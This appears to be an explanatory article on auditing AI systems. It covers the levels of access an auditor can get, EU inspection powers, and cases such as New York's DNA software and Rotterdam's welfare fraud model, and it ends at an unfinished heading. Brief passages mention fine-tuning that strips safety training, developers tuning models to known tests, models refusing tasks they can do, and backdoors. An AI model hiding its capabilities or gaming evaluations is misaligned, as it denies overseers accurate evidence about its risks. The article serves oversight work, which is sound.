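# Auditing AI systems: levels of access, from source code and weights to measured outcomes

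## What an AI audit is and what an auditor can be given

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of its developer's claims about that system, against a stated standard. The system might be a tool that scores loan applicants, or a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The standard might come from a law or from the developer's own advertising. Other industries have long had similar audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of the American car industry, where one federal agency checks vehicles against safety rules and another audits the fuel-economy figures that manufacturers publish.

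An auditor needs a standard, set beforehand, to decide whether a measurement is a pass or a failure. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a developer claims that an image classifier maintains a required accuracy when the images contain a specified kind of noise. The auditor adds that noise to a set of test images, measures the accuracy and compares it with the requirement.

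An audit can examine a document or an organisation as well as software. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a written argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research, which was one section of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the leading companies to examine information security and how managers make safety decisions. An audit in their sense involves both "verification", which means confirming that a particular claim is true, and "evaluation", which means measuring what a system or an organisation is like.

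### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, a company's own staff check its systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the usual purposes, including catching faults in code, training data and models before release, and making sure the company complies with regulations. Outsiders tend not to regard the results as credible or independent. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the auditing unit has, and prefers the term "evaluation" when the product team checks its own product.

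A developer can also commission an audit from someone else. In October 2025, Anthropic released both an internal review and an independent review by METR alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025).

Commissioned audits of the most capable models have become more common since then, and the developer usually has a large say in the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside groups, including the safety lab Apollo Research, that will assess the company's models and safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. There are agreed limits on what the team may see, and the team may explain those limits publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers,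 but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

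Regulators can also audit AI systems, and they may have legal powers to demand what a developer would prefer to keep private. Under European data protection law, for instance, national regulators have broad authority to test whether companies comply.

Academics, journalists, campaigners and sometimes competitors also audit systems from outside, without permission. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, traces this practice to the 1960s, when social scientists began to check whether American employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws. It also describes one of the earliest audits of a computer system, SABRE, which American Airlines had developed for travel agents to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from SABRE's search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US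 Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Auditors with no tie to the developer struggle to get the information they need, and the company may retaliate when they publish.

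Not everyone would call this last kind of work an audit. Metaxa treats it as the normal case, whereas *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires the auditor to have formal access to the system and classes uninvited checks as a different form of oversight. The broad sense of the word covers work with or without formal access, but the two kinds serve different people. A rival airline wanted to expose a fault, while a bank about to buy a scoring tool wants assurance from someone with a right to inspect it.

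The labels for auditors are even less consistent, and "external" is the most likely to mislead. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a paid consultant a third party even though being paid may disqualify the consultant as external.

| Who audits | Cen and Alur | Birhane and colleagues | *Outsider Oversight* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own staff | internal | internal | first party |
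| A firm that the developer hires | external | internal | third party to some, arguably not external |
| A regulator | third party | external | external |
| A researcher or journalist without permission | third party | external | external |

Anyone who reads that a system passed an "external audit" should therefore find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

### Code and weights

An auditor of ordinary software can start with its source code, the instructions that programmers write. If a lender's program rejects everyone who earns less than $20,000 a year, the code contains that rule, and a patient reader will find it.

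A reader cannot learn how a trained model will behave from its source code alone, because the code describes only how to train the model and how to run it. The behaviour depends on the weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's answers fit a collection of examples. Running the model means combining an input with those weights by arithmetic.

A toy credit model shows the difference. Suppose the code computes

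score = a × income + b × missed payments

with income in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores above zero. Programmers wrote the formula, but training sets a and b. With a = 2 and b = −3, an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars and has missed one payment scores 8 − 3 = 5 and gets the loan. Train the same code on other records, so that a = 1 and b = −5, and the same applicant scores 4 − 5 = −1 and goes away with nothing. Somebody who had read only the code could not tell these two models apart.

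In a model this small, the weights are easy to interpret once the auditor has them. A large language model has billions of unlabeled weights, so an auditor may have them all and still be far from understanding what the model will do. The code is still useful because it shows how the developer trained the model, and it may reveal parts of the product outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests before the model receives them.

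### The four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the access a developer can give an auditor into four kinds.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. An auditor of a credit-scoring tool could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

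Grey-box access also lets an auditor see some of a system's internal quantities. For example, a language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and then picking one. If the model refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who can see these probabilities can tell whether the refusal was nearly certain or about as likely as not, which a single answer doesn't show. Casper and colleagues stress that grey-box access varies in degree, depending on which quantities the developer reveals.

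White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the whole model. The auditor can read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how much a result would shift if one of the numbers behind it changed slightly, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. An auditor might fine-tune a language model to find out whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

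Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about how people built the system and how they use it: source code, training data, documents, internal test results and staff. The credit-scoring tool's training records, for example, might cover only people to whom the lender had already granted loans, in which case the tool never had any evidence about how rejected applicants would have repaid. Test applications might reveal odd scores for such applicants, but not the cause. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

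Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are successive levels, each including what the previous ones allow. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. A developer can hand over every document it has without letting the auditor run the system, which rules out any test that depends on queries. It can also give access to the weights but withhold the training data. The phrase "full access" can therefore mislead unless someone lists what it includes. Although many people would think of source code as the inside of a program, this scheme classes it as outside-the-box access and the weights as white-box access.

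Other sources use these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, includes training data in white-box access. It uses "grey-box" only for a company that runs someone else's model and has its logs and standing instructions but not its weights. An audit contract should therefore list the specific items the auditor will receive rather than rely on these terms.

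An auditor's level of access depends roughly on who the auditor is. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have white-box access and trusted third parties grey-box access. Regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. The people with the most access therefore usually have the most to lose from a bad result. This is largely why Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see non-public material, and to see more of it at higher levels of assurance.

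### Outputs, outcomes, bias and malfunction

An output is what a system returns for one input, such as a score, a decision or a text. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result. If a credit tool gives an applicant 580 points, that score is an output. Whether the applicant gets the loan, and whether the loan ruins them financially, are outcomes. An auditor can generate thousands of outputs in an afternoon, but outcomes take time to appear, and somebody else often holds the records.

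Metaxa's group went part of the way from measuring outputs to measuring outcomes in a study that Penn Engineering describes. The researchers collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about abortion law and compared them with the law in each American state. The answers were right about 78% of the time on average, but accuracy ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont, where the law restricts abortion less. The group then combined these measurements of outputs with data on pregnancies by state and estimated that more than 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time. To observe actual outcomes, the researchers would have had to learn who asked a chatbot, who believed it and what they did next.

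Auditors look for two broad kinds of fault, bias and malfunction. Bias is a systematic tilt for or against some group, in the outputs or in the outcomes. Malfunction is a failure to do the system's intended job. Vadlamani and colleagues use the term "functional" for audits that test whether a system still performs as intended once people are using it. A system can have either fault without the other. SABRE was biased but did exactly what its owner wanted, and the airline's president, in Metaxa's paraphrase, replied to the investigation that of course the system was biased in the airline's favour. The abortion chatbots had both faults, because they got the law wrong and did so most often for people in the states with the strictest rules.

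A finding of bias also depends on which standard of fairness the auditor applies. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it produced false alarms more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show how two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when the analysts have not first agreed on a standard.

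### What access can establish and what inspection changes

Researchers disagree about what each kind of access can establish. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum. They think auditors often need some further information, but seldom the full record of how a developer built a system. They value black-box evidence because an auditor can attribute it firmly to the system, but concede that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny, and that interpreting an audit's result requires knowing what access the auditor had.

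The prospect of an audit may also change how a developer behaves before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company expecting an independent review may invest earlier in protective measures, and Casper and colleagues think that having to show auditors its methods can deter a developer from taking risks. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures the effect. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests in advance can adjust the model's answers on those test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

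## Choosing the access that the audit's question needs

An auditor negotiating access can start by asking what evidence would show the claim under audit to be false. The auditor needs at least enough access to obtain that evidence. Supporting the claim usually takes more access, because finding no fault is weak evidence unless the search covered the places where a fault would be.

### From a claim to the evidence

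Suppose an employer claims that its hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates. Because the claim concerns decisions about actual applicants, an auditor could refute it with a list of those decisions and each applicant's sex, without access to the tool. If the tool selected 90 of 300 men and 45 of 300 women, the selection rates would be 30% and 15%.

Black-box access is of limited use here. An auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in sex and find that the tool scores them equally, even though the real selection rates differ. This would happen if the tool marks candidates down for career breaks and a larger share of the women who apply have had one. To support the employer's claim, the auditor needs the complete record of decisions over a stated period, a way to check that nobody is missing from it, and enough cases to make a chance result unlikely. Source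 code and weights are useful only for explaining why the rates differ.

A claim that a model cannot give expert help with a dangerous task, such as breaking into a power company's network, is easy to refute but very hard to support. One black-box conversation is enough to refute it if the model gives the help and an expert confirms that it would work. Repeated refusals don't show that the claim is true, because a model may refuse tasks it can do. To support the claim, the auditor therefore needs at least a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and the ability to turn off any filters around it.

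An auditor can also miss answers that the model gives only rarely. Suppose the helpful-only model gives a working answer to a question once in a thousand tries. An auditor who asks 100 times has a 0.999^100 chance, or about 90%, of never seeing it, and would have to ask about 3,000 times to cut that chance to 5%. Access to the model's probabilities can shorten the search. The auditor writes out a working answer, reads off the probability the model gives to each successive word, and multiplies these together to find how likely the model is to produce that text. This works best for short answers, because the result covers only one wording and the model could give the same help in many others. Even with these methods and fine-tuning, an auditor can support only the narrower claim that the model did not give the help when competent people tried stated methods for a stated time.

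A single unlawful file refutes the claim that a model's training data held no unlawful material, so the least access that can reliably refute it is permission to search the data. Outputs are occasionally enough, because if a model recites pages of a book that the developer had no right to copy, the book was very probably in the data. The absence of recited text is weak evidence of clean data, since models do not reproduce most of what they trained on. To support the claim, the auditor needs all the data from every stage of training and records of where each part came from. The records are needed because an auditor often cannot tell from a file alone whether it is lawful, as a developer may hold a licence for one copy of an article and none for another.

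Access to the model barely helps an auditor check the claim that a developer followed its own safety policy, because the claim is about what people did. A single dated document can refute it. For example, if the policy requires a risk assessment before release and the assessment is dated a week after release, the developer broke the policy. To support the claim, an auditor needs the full set of decision records and internal test reports, along with interviews, because a company can keep orderly minutes of a meeting where nothing was decided.

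Several parties may each hold part of the evidence about what caused an AI system's behaviour. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant, running on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the assistant's instructions and the documents it consulted, so it can look for a planted document or instruction. Only the model's developer can check whether somebody tampered with the training data. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause, with much less confidence. An auditor who is asked why a system behaved as it did should therefore list the possible causes and find out who holds the evidence for each.

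### The Charnock scheme

An audit contract that lists access item by item can use the scheme in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It divides access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time. The scheme is for outside evaluators who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and one of its aims is to reduce false negatives, which are results that show no problem when there is one.

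At the lowest level of model access that Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators have no access before release. They have to test the public product instead, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do and whose usage limits may keep the sample too small. The higher levels are black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but their boundaries differ from those that Casper and colleagues drew in 2024. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning and a view of some activations as grey-box access. They reserve white-box access for evaluators who can see and change all of the model's internal states and can fine-tune it with their own loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise.

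Information about the model covers its training data, its set-up in the product, its safeguards and the developer's internal tests. A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. On internal tests, it might offer only a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A more open developer would explain its methods and sample sizes, and the most open would share full reports and transcripts.

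The scheme then combines the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Queries; versions from different points in training; a helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and raw scores for possible next words; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; direct access to the filters |
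| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with dangerous uses; subjects of safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
| Set-up in the product | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data; settings for generating text | Design of the software around the model |
| Internal tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
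| Safeguards | A list of them; the filters' design and accuracy | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |
| Main added cost | Staff time and possible delay | Clues to the model's design; leaks of ways round its safeguards | Possible reconstruction of weights; more time and supervision |

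The levels provide less access than their short names suggest. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as grey-box access with "substantial information", yet it adds nothing on training data, because no leading company appears to have disclosed more than AL1 includes. AL3 includes a breakdown of the data but not the right to search it, so an auditor with AL3 access might be unable to test the claim about unlawful material. No level includes interviews with staff, which the auditor needs to test the safety-policy claim. The levels suit the question they were designed for, which is whether a model has a dangerous ability. An auditor with a different question should pick items from the three dimensions separately. Charnock and colleagues encourage this and call their scheme a menu.

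Some kinds of access can partly make up for a lack of other access or time. Word probabilities can give a steadier estimate from fewer samples, which helps when time is short, whereas a thousand pages of documentation are of little use to someone with only a week. But even with the complete training data, an evaluator who has only black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

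Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could offer AL2 today. AL3 is more experimental. In January 2026, when they wrote, outside evaluators had used white-box methods on models with public weights but had not piloted them on closed ones. Charnock and colleagues' access levels are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

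### How long evaluators get

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, build the software that a model needs for a long task, or repeat failed runs. These limits matter most for claims that a model cannot do something, because a broken test and an incapable model can produce the same low score.

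The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a benchmark for how much time evaluators need. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, though the European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories to the chapter must give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this a requirement, but because it is only an example, a developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test, and an evaluator with a new method could ask for a longer one.

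Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Five working days would be a quarter of the 20-day benchmark. At least one arrangement made in 2026 is much longer, with Apollo's team due to spend four months inside OpenAI. But this is a placement within the company, not a period for testing one model before release, so it is no evidence that pre-release testing periods have become longer.

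Besides time, evaluators can ask for what the Code says they should receive "as appropriate", including activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. Charnock and colleagues treat full access to activations and gradients as going beyond current practice, but they concede that the Code is open to interpretation. An evaluator whose question needs gradients can cite the Code when requesting them. Signatories also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to the tests.

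The Code also sets a standard for when a search for dangerous abilities has gone far enough. Signatories must try at least as hard to draw out an ability as the people who might misuse the model could. If an audit met this standard and didn't find an ability, the model might still have it, but an attacker with similar skills and resources would probably fail to find it too, which is often what a regulator needs to know.

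Two exceptions weaken the promise of outside evaluation. A signatory can skip it if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe under the Code. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### What access costs the developer

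Staff have to set up the access, supervise its use and answer questions, and the few people who know how to do this securely may have other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and adopting standard terms, to reduce the time spent negotiating.

Waiting for evaluators can also delay a release. A longer test can produce better evidence, but if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

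Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its internal structure, and an evaluator with access to activations and gradients might be able to recover some of the weights. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or probe its filters also learn how to get round its safeguards, and their notes would help an attacker. People who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) has made a matrix that matches types of access to risks, which could help developers and evaluators discuss a specific request for access.

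Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage these costs with technical safeguards, confidentiality agreements and routines from other industries. That is plausible, since companies already volunteer for other outside assessments, but the paper gives no figures for staff hours or delayed sales. The costs are still a good reason to request only the access needed to check the claim. For example, an auditor comparing selection rates would learn almost nothing from the model's weights and would have to keep them secure.

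### What inspectors in the EU can demand

Private auditors depend on a contract for access, while public inspectors have legal powers. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, and for general-purpose models, such as large language models.

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, are the inspectors for most high-risk systems. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 74*, developers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. This access covers much of what an auditor would need to look for unlawful material.

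Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. The article does not mention weights, so an authority could get access to the code but not the weights.

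These powers also took effect before the requirements they help enforce. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, but an amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Until then, an authority can hardly argue that it needs source code to check compliance with them. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

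The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to judge whether the provider complies when the information it has requested is not enough. The article mentions access through a query interface and through other technical means, "including source code".

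The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, as long as the request suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators tried. If it appoints independent experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. As written, these terms allow a thorough test of whether a model has a dangerous ability.

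The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with providers but may use the formal powers where discussion is not enough.

The Commission will find it harder to investigate whether a developer followed its safety policy, because that depends partly on what staff say. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Act gave the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections, except when it acted as a market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendment gives it that role for many AI systems, which could include chatbots, that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises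 in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. Article 92 contains no equivalent power for the model itself. Inspectors who want to question a model developer's staff may therefore have to open an investigation into one of its products, and their questions will have to concern that product.

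## Reading the source code, training data and development records

Source code, training data, internal records and interviews with staff can show an auditor which faults a system's developers knew about. They sometimes also reveal faults that testing the outputs would probably have missed.

### What an auditor looks for in source code

If the system learns from data, the auditor can start by finding the few lines of code that define what the model has to predict and how training scores its errors. A lender might say that its tool finds reliable borrowers, while the code trains it to predict which customers will bring in the most interest and fees. These may be different people, since a customer who often pays late can be very profitable.

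The auditor then looks for rules that programmers wrote by hand around the model. For instance, a filter may discard applications with a blank field before the model scores them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that such rules also help an auditor design tests. If the code sends every applicant under 21 to a manager, the auditor knows to test two otherwise identical applicants aged 20 and 21, a pair that nobody might think to try without seeing the code.

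Reading code can also reveal simple mistakes, but not reliably. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error. Anyone could read the code, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two years. According to Kroll and colleagues, even the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what the tools could detect.

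An auditor also needs to know what other software the program relies on. Most programs use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and the same line of code can behave differently with another version of a library. A request for source code should therefore include the settings and library versions in use.

### A hidden function in New York's DNA software

Auditors learn most from source code when people wrote the decision rule, as with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the program in 2010 to assess whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixture from several people. It was used in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017.

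For more than five years, the office refused to let defence experts examine the code, even if a court ordered the experts to keep it confidential. A federal judge ordered the office to hand it over in a 2016 case, and the experts found a function that could discard evidence helpful to the defence. The office had added it in 2011, soon after FST went into use, without telling the state commission that had approved the program. The function was also inconsistent with the method the office had described in court and in publications.

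FST compares DNA at 15 places on the genome, called loci. For each locus, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. FST multiplies the ratios to get an overall result. The hidden function dropped a locus, whether it helped the prosecution or the defence, whenever the frequencies of the DNA variants observed there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations.

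An invented example shows how much a single locus can matter. Suppose the overall ratio is 4, which the office would describe as "limited support" for the prosecution, and one locus has a ratio of 0.02. If the function drops that locus, the overall ratio becomes 4 ÷ 0.02 = 200, which the office would call "strong" support.

After the judge made the code public, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured the function's effect in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019). They ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the office's own validation study, whose contributors were known. The function dropped data in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%. They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the DNA of 700 non-contributors, and found that the function skewed results towards wrongly including them.

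Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the office meant to harm defendants, and attributed the function to a sloppy fix for another problem. Their results are hard to reconcile with an assistant director's sworn statement that the change did not affect the program's methodology. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) gives a separate account of the function.

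### What training data can reveal

For a system that learned its rule, the training data is often more informative than the code. From 2017 to 2021, for example, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a fraud model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. The model ran 315 pieces of information about each person through 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions, and combined the results into a risk score.

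The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material for an audit of the model. Rotterdam supplied the training code, a list of the inputs, internal evaluations and eventually the trained model. It withheld the training data to protect privacy but sent charts summarising it. The journalists found that the files behind the charts contained the real records, without names. The city later said this should not have happened.

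An auditor can compare training data with the population that the system will judge. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880 of them. The journalists found 52. Age was by far the most important input, according to the city's own evaluation, and the model had learned from very few examples of young people to give them higher risk scores.

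The auditor should also find out what the labels mean. A label is the answer that training treats as correct for each example, and it often stands in for something harder to measure. An American health-care tool, for example, used patients' past costs to represent how ill they were. In Rotterdam, the label for fraud covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so a high score was not evidence that the model had predicted dishonesty.

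Only people the city had already investigated had labels. Investigators had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group under scrutiny, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Lighthouse Reports explains how such a mixture can mislead a model. If tips uncover more violations than other methods, and tips are more often about women, the model will associate being a woman with fraud even if women break the rules no more often than men.

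Unexplained values are also worth asking about. Many recipients had the code 0 in the language field, and the city admitted it did not know what the code meant. The model still flagged people with that code disproportionately often.

The datasets behind large language models and image generators are far too big to read, so auditors have to search and sample them. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material others had overlooked. Access to the data also lets an auditor look for examples an attacker planted, or check whether the questions in a test were already in the training data. If they were, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers.

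### Development records and interviews

Internal test results can show that a developer knew about a fault. Rotterdam's evaluation found that its model was only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If checks on 100 randomly selected people find violations by 21 of them, checks on 100 people selected by a model that is 50% better would find about 32, and the other 68 would be investigated despite having committed no violation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing".

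Auditors can use records of how developers built a system to decide where to look next. For example, Casper and colleagues note that if a system was trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor would have reason to test for particular social biases. If a developer says it has fixed a fault, the auditor can check the fix much better with access to the versions from before and after it. Records of rejected designs are useful for similar reasons. Rotterdam changed its selection of inputs four times before withdrawing the model, and an auditor would want to know what prompted each change and whether it helped.

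Some facts are not in any document, so the auditor has to ask for them. Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to the journalists that it had never used it. Someone who had read only the code might reasonably have concluded that the city ran this test. France's social security agency also told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its welfare model for bias.

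Cases like this support Maurice Chiodo's view that auditors need people more than documents. Chiodo also argues, in Krywko's September 2026 article, that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because without one it cannot audit that role's work. An auditor who has never prepared training data, for instance, may not know which shortcuts to ask about. Interviews are most useful when the auditor asks about particular events and checks the answers against dated records, since staff can misremember or may want to protect a colleague.

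Chiodo also warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may come to see the staff almost as friends, which makes criticism harder.

### Whether an auditor needs the code at all

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair.

Reading the source code is often not enough, because a reader can miss errors and cannot tell whether the disclosed program is the one that made a particular decision. The second problem is worse when the program makes random choices. Each year, the US State Department holds a lottery for 50,000 visas. At the time Kroll and colleagues wrote, its program appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would have produced different winners. Even someone with all the code and applications could not have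 shown that the published winners came from an honest draw, or that an official had not repeated the draw until a favoured name came up.

Disclosure can also do harm. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, tax cheats would learn to avoid them. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose that organisations commit to a rule in advance and later prove they followed it, without revealing the rule.

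Their method relies on two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file, and publishing it doesn't reveal the file's contents. The owner can later release the file and a key so that others can check that the file matches the string. Finding a different file that also matches is practically impossible. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information.

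A lender could combine them as follows:

1. Before it sees any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its decision program.
2. For each applicant, it publishes one commitment to the applicant's data and another to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. If an applicant challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to reveal the files and check them against the commitments.

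The lender could also prove certain facts about the program, for example, that an applicant's score would have been the same if the program had treated them as the other sex.

The visa lottery would need one more step, because its draw has to be both random and repeatable. Kroll and colleagues suggest using a seed, a short number from which the program computes all its other random numbers. The State Department would first commit to its program and the applications, and then a public ceremony or several independent parties would produce the seed. Anyone with the seed, the program and the applications could repeat the draw exactly. The department could still add fake applicants before committing to the list, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically difficult to rule out.

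Developers also have to build the method into a system from the start, and it can be too inefficient for some uses. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show that a rule is a good one. New York's DNA laboratory could have used these tools to prove that it ran the same program in every case, but the program would still have been discarding evidence, a flaw that someone had to read the code to find.

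In Rotterdam, by contrast, the code would have revealed little by itself, since it contained the procedure for building the 500 trees but not the decision rules that the trees learned. The journalists needed the trained model to measure how it treated different groups. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. In a similar experiment, people who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement were over 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had passed it about two years earlier.

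These figures show that the model treated the groups differently, but not whether it was less accurate for some of them. To test that, the journalists would have needed to know who had broken the rules, and the city withheld this information. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It has not used the model since the start of 2022 and tried but failed to develop a better one, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*.

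### Why an auditor must also look at results

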